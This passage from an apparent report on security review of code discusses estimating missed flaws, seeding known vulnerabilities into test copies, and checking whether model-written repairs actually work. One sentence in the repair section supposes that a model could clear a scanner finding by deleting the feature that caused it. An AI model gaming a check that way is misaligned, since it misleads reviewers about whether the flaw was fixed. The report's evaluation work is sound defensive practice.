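The method overestimates the total when reviewers look for different things. In OpenMRS, the scanners found 823 vulnerabilities and the improvised attacks found 185, with only one in common. The formula gives a total of 152,255, which reflects the difference between the techniques more than the number of vulnerabilities in the program. Capture-recapture therefore suits people or models doing the same job, and its result is then best treated as a minimum.

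### Seeding known flaws

A team can measure its miss rate more directly by putting known flaws into a test copy of the program and counting how many get through. The simplest way to do this is to undo the fix for a past vulnerability in the copy and submit the change for review. The copy must have no route to the live system, and one person should keep a full list of the seeded flaws and delete the copy afterwards. Reviewers should know that such exercises take place, but not which changes are part of them. Some of the changes must be sound, as in a paired test.

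The table shows how the margin of error shrinks if the process misses a fifth of the seeded flaws:

| Seeded flaws | Missed | 95% confidence interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |

Fifty seeded flaws are enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate, and halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many. Even if the process catches all 50, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

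These intervals account only for chance. If the seeds are easier to find than real flaws, adding more of them only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for a total of over 80 years of processor time on programs with artificial bugs. The fuzzers found most of the artificial bugs, including all 106 in one text-matching library, but none of the 50 known real bugs in the programs. The researchers think this was probably because the artificial bugs sat close to the main path through each program, where fuzzers quickly arrive.

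The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of seeds. Suppose a process catches 90% of weak password hashes and 30% of missing checks. With 40 hashes and 10 missing checks, it catches 39 of 50 seeds, or 78%. With 10 hashes and 40 missing checks, it catches 21, or 42%. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) warns that the choice of bug types can shift a tool's measured detection rate in this way, and that the real mix is hard to know. Reporting a separate miss rate for each form of flaw is therefore safer than reporting one overall figure.

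A company's history is also biased, because it contains only flaws that somebody found. As with the old flaws used to test a scanner, the seeded flaws should include some that outsiders reported or attackers exploited, and some in code that rarely runs, such as error handling.

The team can then use the miss rate to estimate how many real flaws the process missed. If it misses 20% of realistic seeds and finds 40 real flaws in three months, there were probably about 50, and about 10 got through. Whenever the team later finds one of those, it can work out which check should have caught the flaw and add that flaw to the next set of seeds.

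### Checking the repairs

Some pipelines repair the flaws they find. In Surikov's pipeline, from August 2026, a model writes a program, which two scanners and the same model then review. The model repairs the program, and the scanners run again. Even when the model was given both its own review and the scanners' reports, between 25% and 35% of the programs, depending on the model, had findings after repair.

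Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Sonnet 4.6 had the cleanest code after repair. 75% of Sonnet's repaired programs had no findings, compared with 70% for Opus. A team that plans to use automatic repair should compare models on the repaired code. But Surikov didn't test whether the programs still worked, and a model could have cleared a finding by deleting the feature that caused it.

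*Why LLMs Fail* tested repairs for both security and function and found that only 24.8% were fully correct. About half neither removed the vulnerability nor kept the program working. Among repairs for faulty input validation, 95% compiled but none fixed the flaw. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) also ran both kinds of test and found that models succeeded mostly with simple repairs and rarely with those that needed substantial edits.

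A partial repair often blocks only one form of an attack. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied applications that act on a language model's output, for example by running database commands it writes. On average, 72.3% of the generated repairs passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. Many filtered out particular keywords or protected one route through the program and left other routes open.

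A recheck should start with the request that exposed the flaw, then try variations and other routes to the same data. For the invoice page, Ana must no longer be able to open Ben's invoice, either on the page or as a PDF. She must still be able to open her own, and the company's accountant must be able to open both. The repaired code should then go through every check again, because the repair may have introduced a new flaw. If a second repair also fails, a person should take over, since repeated revision by a model can add vulnerabilities.

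A team can also use the findings to prevent later flaws. Einstein and colleagues used scanner results to rewrite a model's standing instructions automatically, which reduced flagged vulnerabilities by up to 48% without making the code less likely to pass its tests. Because they used the scanner both to guide the rewriting and to measure the result, they could have missed flaws that its rules don't cover.

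### Which check for which flaw

The table matches the seven forms of flaw to the checks most likely to find them. "Scanner" includes searches for misleading characters and comparisons with lists of known vulnerable packages. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence on each check, not measured rates. They apply when the reader has been told to look for security problems and the reviewer model can open the whole repository.

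Methods that run the code can miss different flaws. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that fuzzing can miss flaws that need specific inputs, while people who attack a program by hand can find complex flaws but overlook simple ones that a tool would report every time. In OpenMRS, planned manual attacks found 13 of the 17 severe login and identity flaws, and the scanners found two. None of the four techniques found vulnerable third-party packages, because the researchers had left out the tools that look for them.

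| Form of flaw | Person reading | Scanner | Reviewer model | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check is missing | Possible, with written rules | Unlikely without a custom rule | Possible | Likely, if a test tries the forbidden action |
| Arithmetic fails at the edges | Possible | Possible | Likely for memory errors | Likely, with generated inputs and a memory checker |
| An unsafe choice works | Likely for familiar mistakes | Likely, if a rule exists | Likely | Possible, with a targeted attack |
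| The flaw spans several functions | Unlikely from the change alone | Likely, if it can follow the data | Possible | Possible |
| Timing | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible, if a test controls the order of events |
| The flaw is in someone else's package | Possible, by checking the publisher | Likely for known vulnerabilities | Possible | Unlikely |
| The screen misleads | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible, if a test covers the altered behaviour |
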